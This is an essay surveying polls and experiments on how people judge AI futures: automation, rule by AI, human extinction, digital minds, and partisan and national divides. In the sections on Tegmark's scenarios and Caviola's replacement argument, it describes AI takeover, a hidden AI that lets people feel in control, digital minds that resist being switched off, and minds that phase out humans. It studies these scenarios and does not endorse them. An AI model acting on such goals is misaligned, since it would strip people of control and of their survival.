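Friis and Riley found that the protected jobs tend to involve caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership. People seem to value many of these jobs partly because a human does them. For example, running 100 metres in five seconds would not make a robot a great athlete, and a grieving family may want a priest who also expects to die. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) similarly found that five moral qualities, including unnaturalness and dishonesty, explained over 90% of the variation in how acceptable Americans found 100 uses of AI. When Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) asked voters what people should do if AI takes over more work, care and human connection were also among the most common themes.

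These objections do not necessarily count against full automation. An economy that needed no human labour could still have human priests, athletes and therapists, if people wanted them. Someone could find a robot priest repugnant and still welcome a world in which nobody has to file documents for a living.

Support for automating 58% of occupations is not the same as support for a world without work, because participants judged jobs one at a time and could accept the loss of each without accepting the loss of all. Friis and Riley did not ask people about automating their own jobs, and Riley warns that people may become less comfortable once it happens. Asking for a second rating straight after describing a better AI may also have nudged some participants to change their answers.

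Nobody has measured how different religious or national groups would judge a prosperous society in which AI does all the work. The Collective Intelligence Project came closest by asking people which of two heavily automated societies they preferred, but it didn't ask whether either would be a success or a catastrophe.

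## Rule by AI and the replacement of humanity

In the full automation future, human labour is no longer needed, but people may still decide what the machines do. Under rule by AI, people survive but AI makes those decisions. In the replacement future, no people remain. Rule by AI and replacement should be judged separately because some people mainly want humanity to survive, while others would take little comfort in survival if humans no longer governed themselves.

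### Who is in charge in Tegmark's scenarios

Tegmark's twelve scenarios cover many combinations of survival and control. The table below sorts them, using Conn's summary.

| Scenario | Do humans survive? | Who is in charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian Utopia | Yes, alongside cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences | No single ruler; property rights keep the peace |
| Egalitarian Utopia | Yes, alongside cyborgs and uploads | No single ruler; nobody owns property |
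| Enslaved God | Yes | Humans, who confine a superintelligent AI and exploit it |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | Mostly humans, but an AI stops them building another superintelligence |
| 1984 | Yes | A human surveillance state that bans some AI research |
| Reversion | Yes | Humans, who live much as the Amish do |
| Benevolent Dictator | Yes | An AI that openly enforces strict rules |
| Protector God | Yes | An AI that hides and lets people feel in control |
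| Zookeeper | Some | An AI that keeps humans like zoo animals |
| Descendants | No | AIs that people see as worthy heirs |
| Conquerors | No | AIs that got rid of people |
| Self-destruction | No | Nobody; humans die out before building superintelligence |

A future under human control can still be bad. Humans are firmly in charge in the "1984" scenario, and the captors in "Enslaved God" could use their AI for terrible ends. People can also approve of rule by AI, as most do in "Benevolent Dictator".

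The Protector God scenario helps to separate two objections to AI rule. The AI makes people as happy as it can while preserving their feeling that they control their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. Someone who objects that living under a machine would be humiliating might have no complaint, because nobody would feel humiliated. Someone who thinks people should actually govern themselves might like this future less than the open dictatorship, where people at least know they have lost self-government.

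*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents answers from the first 14,866 people to complete a questionnaire that accompanied Tegmark's book. It asked which of his twelve scenarios they preferred, whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should control it if it arrived, and whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious. The Future of Life Institute published the results as charts that it planned to keep updating, and the text doesn't give the percentages. The percentages would be weak evidence anyway, because the respondents chose to take part and were probably more interested in AI than most people. Knowing which scenario someone prefers also doesn't tell us which of the other eleven they would call catastrophes.

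### Public support for human control

In September 2026 the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 US adults, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave priority to human control.

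Some respondents were probably thinking of an AI that escapes its makers and hurts people, and they might accept a benevolent AI ruler if they were sure it was safe. Others may have meant that humans should make the important decisions no matter how well an AI would make them. The pollsters asked about government priorities today, so the answers do not show how many people would call a peaceful world under AI rule a catastrophe.

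The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, found that 85% of Americans think AIs should remain subservient to humans, while 71% think sentient AIs deserve respect (cited in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?*). If the same people answered both questions, at least 56% must hold both views. They evidently don't see an AI's feelings as a reason to let it rule, or even to treat it as an equal.

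### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

AI executives argued publicly about human control in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems if it can do so safely. People who hold this view often compare it to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, if AI could cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical.

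Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei told the *New York Times* that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, though he presented this as only one possible economy and said human values could guide it. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions than AI would. An old Anthropic slide disclosed in a lawsuit described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", which could mean either an AI that rules, like Tegmark's Benevolent Dictator, or one that is confined, like his Enslaved God.

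Executives at rival companies rejected the idea of a handover but did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", Castro reports. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, argued from Genesis that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, not to robots.

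Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the handover view is extremely common in AI safety circles, but that some people who hold it don't think a handover would be good. Musk has predicted that humans will be like pet Labradors once superintelligence arrives, but he has also backed technology to boost human brains so that people keep an advantage.

Amodei replied the day the article appeared that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, and said that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, this would not justify giving up self-determination. He also accused Axios of blurring the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he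 had called for democratic oversight. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic, presumably those Mills had quoted. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction works well for a car, because the passenger still chooses the destination, but less well for the economy in his essay, where AI systems would decide what people deserve rewards for. That is much closer to governing than to completing a task. Many life-critical decisions combine a task with governing. An AI that reads a scan better than a doctor is performing a task, but one that chooses which patient gets the only available liver is also deciding whose life matters more.

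People could also lose control without any formal handover. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will still understand finance, politics or science. Voters could then keep electing governments that approve whatever their AI systems recommend, because no human could tell whether the advice was good. Amodei also worries about AI building its own successors with too little supervision, and he says people may need to slow or stop that kind of automation.

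The executives' statements are weak evidence of how they would classify a future under AI rule. They were arguing about whether people should choose a handover, and none of those quoted said whether a happy world under a benevolent AI would be a catastrophe. They also have commercial reasons to sound protective of humans. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, in which they talk about human control but build much the same products as everyone else. Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of handing decisions to AI because they fear it will feed a public backlash.

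### How bad people think extinction would be

People would still be alive to enjoy or resent a world ruled by AI, but not one in which AI had replaced them. The closest evidence on how ordinary people judge replacement comes from experiments about human extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) questioned about 2,500 people. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes.

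They then tested whether people consider extinction much worse than a catastrophe that humanity survives. Following a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, they asked participants to rank three outcomes:

- (A) there is no catastrophe;
- (B) a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population;
- (C) a catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

Most participants ranked A best and C worst. The researchers asked those participants whether the difference in badness was greater between A and B or between B and C. In a world of eight billion people, B kills 6.4 billion and C kills the other 1.6 billion as well, so someone who thinks mainly about the deaths will say the difference between A and B is greater. Someone who thinks mainly about future generations will choose the difference between B and C, because humanity can recover from B but not from C. Schubert and colleagues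 describe people who give this answer as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Different participants read different versions of the outcomes. In one version the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, and in another it left people alive but unable to have children. A third version included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived. In the "utopia" version, survivors would have a very long future, better than today "in every conceivable way", without war, crime or sadness. The researchers also gave the basic and utopia versions to Oxford students and to people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

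| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

In the basic version, most of the public and most people focused on existential risk gave opposite answers. Only 28 people in the latter group answered this version, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. In the utopia version, large majorities of every group gave the same answer. So the public does seem to care about humanity's long-term future, at least when someone describes it and promises that it will be good. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people otherwise focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what comes later.

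These results don't show how people would judge replacement by AI, because no version included AI successors. When humans died out in the utopia version, all their knowledge and culture disappeared with them. Conscious AIs could preserve that knowledge and live happily for millions of years. Participants who regretted the lost happiness might welcome such successors and those who regretted the loss of humans would not, but both groups would have given the same answer in the experiment.

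The sterility version comes closest to Shiller's future, because humanity dies out without anyone being killed. In this version, the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad doubled. The American share rose from 19% to 29%, but chance could explain that increase. Many people therefore seem to see the end of humanity as a loss even when nobody is killed, although a catastrophe that makes everyone sterile is very different from a population that chooses to have fewer children.

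Total utilitarians think the world improves whenever a happy person comes into existence, and they need some such principle to argue that happy AIs could make up for the absence of humans. Schubert and colleagues also asked the 183 Americans whether adding a happy person makes the world better, and the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 ("definitely not better") to 7 ("definitely better"). People this lukewarm about creating happy humans seem unlikely to accept human extinction for the sake of happy AIs.

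The percentages also omit anyone who did not rank A best and C worst, which was about a third of the Oxford students in the basic version. Some of them may have preferred extinction to life in a ruined world, and such people might find a peaceful replacement easier to accept.

The samples were British and American, so they cannot show whether people elsewhere would answer the same way. Psychologists have since studied the subject across cultures, for example in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026). But no published experiment seems to compare extinction with and without AI successors. Researchers could add a fourth outcome to Parfit's three, in which everyone dies and conscious AIs build the utopia instead, and see how many people still find extinction uniquely bad.

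### What people think of digital minds

People's reactions to such an outcome would depend partly on whether they believed the AIs could feel anything. In July 2024 Carter Allen and Caviola asked 400 Americans to imagine computers that simulate whole human beings, body and brain, in exact detail. They described both these digital humans and chimpanzees as having the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological humans. Participants then rated both on scales from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the same as a typical human.

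| Average rating | Chimpanzees | Digital humans |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 57 | 77 |
| Capacity to suffer | 87 | 54 |
| How bad it would be to harm one | 84 | 44 |

Many participants evidently did not believe what they had read about digital suffering. Their doubts seem to have strongly affected their answers, because their ratings of how bad it would be to harm a being depended much more on how much they thought it could suffer than on its intelligence. Many people polled about a future in which AIs replace humanity would probably have the same doubts, even if they were told that the AIs were conscious.

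These views may be easy to change. Some participants then had a short conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which argued that harming a digital human would be as wrong as harming a biological one. Their average rating for harm rose from 44 to 57, but some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports even stronger doubts in experiments with 3,455 people. Participants imagined future AIs indistinguishable from humans in behaviour, appearance and function, and on average rated them about as conscious as an ant. Many people gave very low ratings, but others gave very high ones. Ratings rose when experts vouched for the AI's consciousness, or when the AI was an exact digital copy of a human brain. They rose most when the AI had gradually developed from a human and kept that person's memories. People might therefore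 accept the descendants of uploaded humans as heirs more readily than they would accept machines built from scratch.

People who stop doubting AI consciousness may still prefer humans. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments about robots that seem perfectly human in appearance and mind. Participants denied them qualities such as a soul, empathy and consciousness, largely because the robots were not biological. People felt more comfortable with the robots when they were described as capable of consciousness, but still worried about losing what makes humans distinctive. In interviews, many people said that being a living organism has value in itself.

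Self-interest may also affect what people believe about artificial minds. Participants who read about robots doing hazardous work were less willing to accept that the robots could understand harm, and showed less moral concern for them. De Freitas and colleagues compare this to meat-eaters who play down the minds of the animals they eat. These experiments mostly concerned robots in jobs such as customer service, so they are only indirect evidence about robots that replace humanity. But if people doubt robot minds when it suits them, they would have a much stronger motive to doubt the minds of robots that would replace them.

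Many Americans would rather nobody built conscious AI. The Sentience Institute has tracked their views since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66% of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults supported a ban on developing sentient AI in late 2024. An earlier wave found that 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. Either ban would prevent the replacement future, but supporting a ban on sentient AI doesn't prove that people fear replacement. Some supporters may want to spare the AIs from suffering, a reason that could persuade others besides Shiller's critics.

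Pauketat and colleagues also found that samples from Prolific, the recruitment platform that Allen and Caviola used, can misrepresent the public. Only 57% of a Prolific sample supported the ban on sentient AI. Prolific users were less worried about AI than other Americans and showed less moral concern for it, even after the researchers accounted for demographic differences. The wider public might therefore value digital humans somewhat more than the 400 participants did, and also fear them more.

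### How people might choose their own replacement

Caviola argued in 2025 that digital minds could replace humanity without a war, even if their values did not differ from ours. His argument concerns digital minds that want to run their own lives, own property and avoid being switched off. He contrasts them with willing servants, which are content to be owned and to obey.

People would have many reasons to create independent minds. Some customers might find friendship with a willing servant inauthentic. A convincing copy of a dead parent would need to care about its freedom, as the parent did, and uploaded people would keep the desires they had before. Others might think it wrong to design a conscious being to serve. Engineers could also create independent minds by accident, for example if AI agents came to want autonomy because it helped them reach their goals.

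Once such minds existed, people might feel morally obliged to give them rights. Governments could do this gradually, or a court could decide that existing laws already protected them. Digital minds that could earn wages, own companies and vote might then become richer and far more numerous than humans. But Caviola argues that if copying a mind is cheap, competition among the copies could push their wages down to the cost of their computing power, leaving them with little wealth or bargaining power.

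If digital minds gained control, they would have to decide how much to spend on biological humans. Caviola asks readers to imagine a group of people whose good lives would cost society a trillion dollars in total, and suggests that society might humanely phase them out. Digital minds could reason the same way about us, because human lives would cost so much more than theirs. They would not need to be strict utilitarians, since people with ordinary human values might reach the same conclusion if the difference in cost were large enough.

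In Caviola's scenario, humans could go extinct without anyone choosing extinction. People choose companions, copies of their parents, and fair treatment for beings who ask for it, and many of those choices look kind when they are made. Each might win majority support even if most voters would reject the final outcome. The word "voluntary" therefore needs care, because Shiller's last humans know that they are the last, whereas Caviola's voters might not realise what they had agreed to until they were a powerless minority. Caviola thinks most people today would find replacement by digital minds unsettling or abhorrent, but says that whether it would be bad depends on one's values.

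Public opinion is currently an obstacle to the step on which the argument depends. In an earlier wave of the AIMS survey, only 38% of Americans supported legal rights for sentient AI, and people who think an advanced AI is about as conscious as an ant are unlikely to support letting it vote. But these people have never had a digital friend that pleads not to be switched off, and that experience might change their minds. Experts cited by Caviola expect that, within a decade of digital minds being created, most citizens will accept that they exist, about half will support basic protection from harm, and about a third will go further and support civil rights. Even then, supporters of full civil rights would be a minority, so the argument requires either a further change in public opinion or courts that act ahead of it.

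Caviola is very unsure how plausible his story is, and he lists reasons why digital minds might keep humans around. They might look after us as people look after their grandparents, value us as a rare species, or respect our laws and property. Keeping us alive might also take almost no resources. He suggests that separate jurisdictions could improve our chances, with humans governing Earth and digital minds governing the rest of the universe. People who mainly want humanity to survive and rule itself might accept that arrangement, though it would last only as long as the much more powerful digital minds chose to respect it.

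## Political, national and professional divisions

Moral outlooks usually change slowly, so if party, country or profession gave people a settled view of which AI futures are good, the more worried groups should stay more worried from year to year. In the United States, Republicans were the more worried party in 2023, but Democrats were by 2026. Party membership, at least, does not seem to give people such a settled view.

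### How the American parties changed places

*General attitudes toward AI* describes an early survey that GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, published in 2019. The researchers defined AI for respondents, showed them five applications, such as translation and diagnosing disease, and asked how far they supported developing it. Overall, 41% supported it and 22% opposed it. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans, and people with no religion were more supportive than Christians, even after the researchers allowed for age, education and income. Support also varied widely with income, from 33% in households earning less than $30,000 a year to 59% in those earning more than $100,000.

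Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked a different question, whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) gives the answers by party. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that concern was about 15 points higher among Republicans than Democrats in both 2021 and 2023.

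*Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from the polling firm YouGov, compares the shares of liberals and conservatives who were concerned in 2023 and in September 2026 that AI would end humanity. Another September 2026 poll, reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), asked how serious the risks of AI are. Earlier that year, YouGov asked 2,177 citizens whether they were concerned that any technology, including AI, would end the human race.

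| Poll | Answer | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop, 2021 | More concerned than excited | 31% | mid-40s |
| Anderson and Bishop, 2023 | More concerned than excited | 46% | 59% |
| Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) |
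| YouGov, early 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end humanity | 46% | 37% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) |
| YouGov, September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |

GovAI and Pew asked different questions, but both initially found Democrats more favorable to AI than Republicans, so the parties seem to have switched positions only once, some time after 2023. On AI in daily life, Republicans became less concerned and Democrats more concerned, and the national figure hardly moved (52% in 2023, 50% in 2025). On extinction, conservatives' level of worry stayed about the same, while liberals grew much more worried.

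In two 2026 polls, independents were at least as negative about AI as Democrats. Early in the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 52% of independents expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years, compared with 47% of Democrats and 42% of all respondents. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 64% of independents and 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable view of AI. Loyalty to the Democratic Party can't explain the independents' views, so it may make more sense to ask why Republicans have become calmer than why Democrats have become more anxious.

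### Who governs, and whose side the companies are on

Democrats may have become more skeptical of AI regulation because Republicans now run the government. In August 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Anderson and Bishop report that in spring 2025, Democrats trusted the European Union more than the United States to regulate AI (54% to 36%), while Republicans trusted the United States more (54% to 33%). People who expect bad government will expect AI to turn out worse under it, even if their view of a good future hasn't changed.

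Opinions of AI companies have followed a similar path. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas two years earlier the parties had agreed. In those two years, the heads of several large technology companies attended Trump's inauguration, and Musk went to work for his administration. The Washington Times (2026) connects the change to an administration that favours AI and deregulation, and cites a poll of company reputations in which Democrats had almost no favourable view of AI firms. In the same poll, though, 35% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, so quite a few people may like AI but distrust the companies that sell it.

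Between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president, concern about AI in daily life rose by 15 points among Democrats and by about as much among Republicans, so party politics cannot explain all of the change. Most of the national increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the share of Americans who were mainly concerned rose from 38% to 52%. Ipsos (2026), which polls people in 32 countries, found a similar pattern elsewhere, as almost all of the growth in nervousness since 2022 came in that one year. The parties therefore reacted alike to the new technology at first and diverged later.

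Partisans also do not always believe people on their own side. Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tests political messages, told people they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, even though Musk had worked for Trump. Perhaps conservatives discounted any warning from the technology industry, or the other two names put them off. Respondents supported six policies, including a "kill switch" for AI and stricter export controls on chips, whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

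Some differences between the parties do look like differences in values. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to be concerned about technology's effect on economic inequality (70% to 44%) and the environment (75% to 39%). Republicans were more likely to be concerned about its effect on moral values (75% to 63%). A Democrat who expects a few owners to keep all the proceeds and a Republican who expects idleness to corrupt people could both reject the full automation future, but a generous guaranteed income would reassure only the Democrat.

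Even so, a person's politics is a poor predictor of how worried they are. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and decision-making, asked Americans about 16 possible worries and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. All the demographic factors together explained 8% of the variation, and only spirituality and being a woman had a notable effect. The suffering of AIs, which troubles many defenders of digital minds, ranked last among the 16 worries, well below the rest.

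### The divided American right

Republican averages also combine people who want very different futures. The investor Marc Andreessen, a Trump supporter, argued in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI will cost lives. Senator Josh Hawley, also a Trump supporter, attacked transhumanism in a 2025 speech to the National Conservatism Conference and presents AI as a threat to working people. Joe Allen, who covers transhumanism for Steve Bannon's populist talk show, describes its "war against humanity" in his book *Dark Aeon* (2023).

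The two camps have fought mainly over who may regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from Trump's budget bill a measure that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a research group that promotes marriage and family life, polled voters about such measures three times in 2025 and found overwhelming opposition in both parties. The Institute takes a side in this argument, and voters' support for state regulation of chatbots doesn't show what they think about uploading. But the Institute's involvement shows that social conservatives who worry about children and family life don't regard the industry as an ally.

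These factions would probably disagree more sharply over enhancement and uploading than the two parties do. Most highly religious Americans say that brain chips cross a line, and many of them vote for the same party as the investors who want to build the chips.

### How the wording changes the fear

Worry about AI is now too common to be confined to one political party. In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but would rather slow development than stop it. Similarly, 47% of Quinnipiac's respondents favoured slowing development, while 30% favoured stopping it until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful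 systems.

The percentages fall as the questions become more demanding. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some voters who expect extinction but prioritize other issues may think it will happen long after they die or that no politician can prevent it. Others may not have meant their answer very seriously.

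An older YouGov poll asked Americans about nine ways humanity might die out. 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to cause this, and 25% said the same about an alien invasion. People seem willing to call almost any disaster "somewhat likely" when a pollster suggests it, so changes in such answers over time are more informative than the percentages themselves.

There is another reason not to infer values from the party gap on extinction. Most Americans whom Schubert and colleagues questioned called extinction bad. When 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives express concern, the most likely explanation is that liberals think the danger is greater or trust the people in charge less. The gap doesn't show that conservatives would mind extinction less. Much of the worry is about people misusing AI rather than about autonomous AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned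 about humans using AI to harm humanity, compared with 33% who were more concerned about AI agents doing so.

### Do East Asians welcome what Westerners fear?

Two large surveys make it possible to check the common claim that East Asians are more comfortable than Westerners with intelligent machines. People who make this claim credit Buddhism and Shinto, or the friendly robots in Japanese comics, and say that Western audiences grew up on *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*.

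*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers to Pew's question about daily life from 25 countries, not including China. In March and April 2026, Ipsos asked 23,532 adults in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous and, separately, whether they make them excited. Pew's respondents had to say which feeling was stronger, while Ipsos respondents could say yes to both.

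| Country | Pew: mainly concerned | Pew: equally both | Pew: mainly excited | Ipsos: nervous | Ipsos: excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | – | – | – | 40% | 83% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 40% | 74% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 31% | 47% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 63% | 79% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 41% | 37% |
| Sweden | 31% | 45% | 22% | 57% | 36% |
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 64% | 33% |

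China fits the claim best. South Koreans were the least worried in Pew's survey, but most had mixed feelings, and the share who were mainly excited was the same as in Sweden. Japan fits badly, despite its association with friendly robots. Japanese answers to Pew's question were almost the same as German ones, and on Ipsos's question the Japanese were exactly as excited as Spaniards and Italians. They were less nervous than most people but not especially excited.

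The surveys don't support the "Western" half of the claim either. About 50% of Americans, Australians and Italians were mainly concerned about AI, while the shares in Sweden and Germany were closer to Japan's. In the Ipsos survey, Latin Americans were more often excited than nervous (56% to 47%), and Peruvians and South Africans were much more excited than the Japanese.

Ipsos suggests a different divide, between countries where people want to protect what they have and countries where they want to change it. Excitement about AI tends to be higher where more people believe it will improve the national economy. Economic expectations, more than religion or comics, would then explain why people in India and Indonesia are so enthusiastic and people in Canada are not. But the evidence is a correlation between countries, and the Ipsos samples in some poorer countries overrepresent educated city-dwellers,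 who may expect to gain more from AI than their compatriots.

In India, survey results depend heavily on the method. Only 16% of Indians told Pew's interviewers that they were mainly excited, but 79% of Ipsos's Indian respondents said AI products excited them and 63% said the products made them nervous. The two surveys partly describe different people. Pew interviewed a nationally representative sample face to face, and only 14% of the Indians in it had heard a lot about AI. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) notes that excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common worldwide and often occur in the same person.

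Concern about AI can differ more between age groups within a country than between countries. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that 59% of Greeks aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. That 41-point gap is wider than the 34-point gap between the United States and South Korea, the two extremes among the countries surveyed. People who were mainly excited were not the largest group in any country.

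Culture may influence what people want AI to be like more than how much they like it. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Xiao Ge, Chunchen Xu and colleagues surveyed European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people about their ideal AI. They started from cultural psychology's distinction between independent cultures, where people see themselves as separate from their surroundings and try to control them, and interdependent cultures, where people see themselves as part of their surroundings and expect each to influence the other.

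Ge and colleagues found that, compared with European Americans, Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to feel connected to it. The Chinese respondents were also more likely to want AI that could influence people. African Americans resembled the Chinese respondents in some ways and the European Americans in others, so even "American" is too broad a category here. Ge and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and comparing China with the United States doesn't show what people in Japan or South Korea want from AI.

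This is one of the few cross-cultural findings about an ideal rather than a fear. It might mean that Chinese people would object less to a future under AI rule than Americans, who strongly favour human control. But people can want an AI companion that challenges their opinions without wanting AI to govern them.

### Experts and the public

The gap between people who work on AI and everyone else is much wider. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts between August and October 2024. The experts were authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences who lived in the United States and confirmed that their work related to AI.

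| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

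Most of these are differences in forecasts. Experts expected AI to go well, and three-quarters of them expected to gain from it themselves. This may be because they know more about the technology, or because their own prospects influence their view of everyone else's. But 62% of them expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, almost twice the share of the public who did. In both groups, only about one in ten thought AI would be good for elections, and majorities worried that the government would regulate AI too little.

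The experts also disagreed with one another. Among them, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, a gap about two-thirds as large as the one between experts and the public. Six in ten academics had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts in private business. The sample included only experts who chose to answer, and Pew did not weight it to match the profession. The survey is also two years old, and the experts may have become less optimistic since then, as the public has.

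Familiarity with technology does not reliably make people less afraid of human extinction. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end humanity, about the same as the 41% of all Americans who were. In YouGov's older poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were worried about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. These results suggest that the experts could be optimistic about jobs and medicine and still fear extinction, although most of the respondents were not AI researchers.

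### Questions closer to a verdict

These polls measured worry and expectation. None of them described an enhanced, uploaded, automated or human-free world and asked whether it would be good, so inferring a verdict on such a future means guessing what respondents were imagining. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten mentioned chatbots and only one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. A respondent who is "more concerned than excited" is probably thinking about scams, homework and their job.

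A survey GovAI published in 2019 came closer to asking people to judge a specified future. It asked about the long-run effect on humanity of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant work better than a typical human. This is close to the full automation future. Of the respondents, 12% chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction" and 21% chose "on balance bad". But respondents still had to predict how such machines would turn out, because the question did not specify whether the proceeds would be shared or whether the machines would obey.

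In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), about 66% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will let humanity push beyond its current limits, which is what transhumanists hope for. But 59% agreed that it will "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", and 64% that it will make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. If the same people answered the first two questions, at least a quarter of them agreed with both statements. These people share the transhumanists' forecast but don't consider it an unmixed success.

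## How much of the disagreement is about facts and how much about values

Decision theorists use a simple sum to separate what people expect to happen from how good or bad they would find it. They list the ways a future could turn out, multiply the probability a group gives each outcome by the value it places on that outcome, and add up the results:

*J = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …*

Here *J* is the group's overall judgment, each *p* is a probability, and each *v* is a value on a scale from −10 (terrible) to +10 (wonderful).

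### Two disputes that look alike

Suppose two groups judging the full automation future both think it could end in only two ways. Either people flourish, which both value at +10, or they lose control of the machines, which both value at −10. The first group puts the chance of flourishing at 70% and the second at 30%.

- First group: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = +4
- Second group: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−10) = −4

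If a pollster stipulated that people would flourish, both groups would answer +10 and no longer disagree. Without that stipulation, one group would be in favour and the other against, and the pollster might mistakenly conclude that they want different things.

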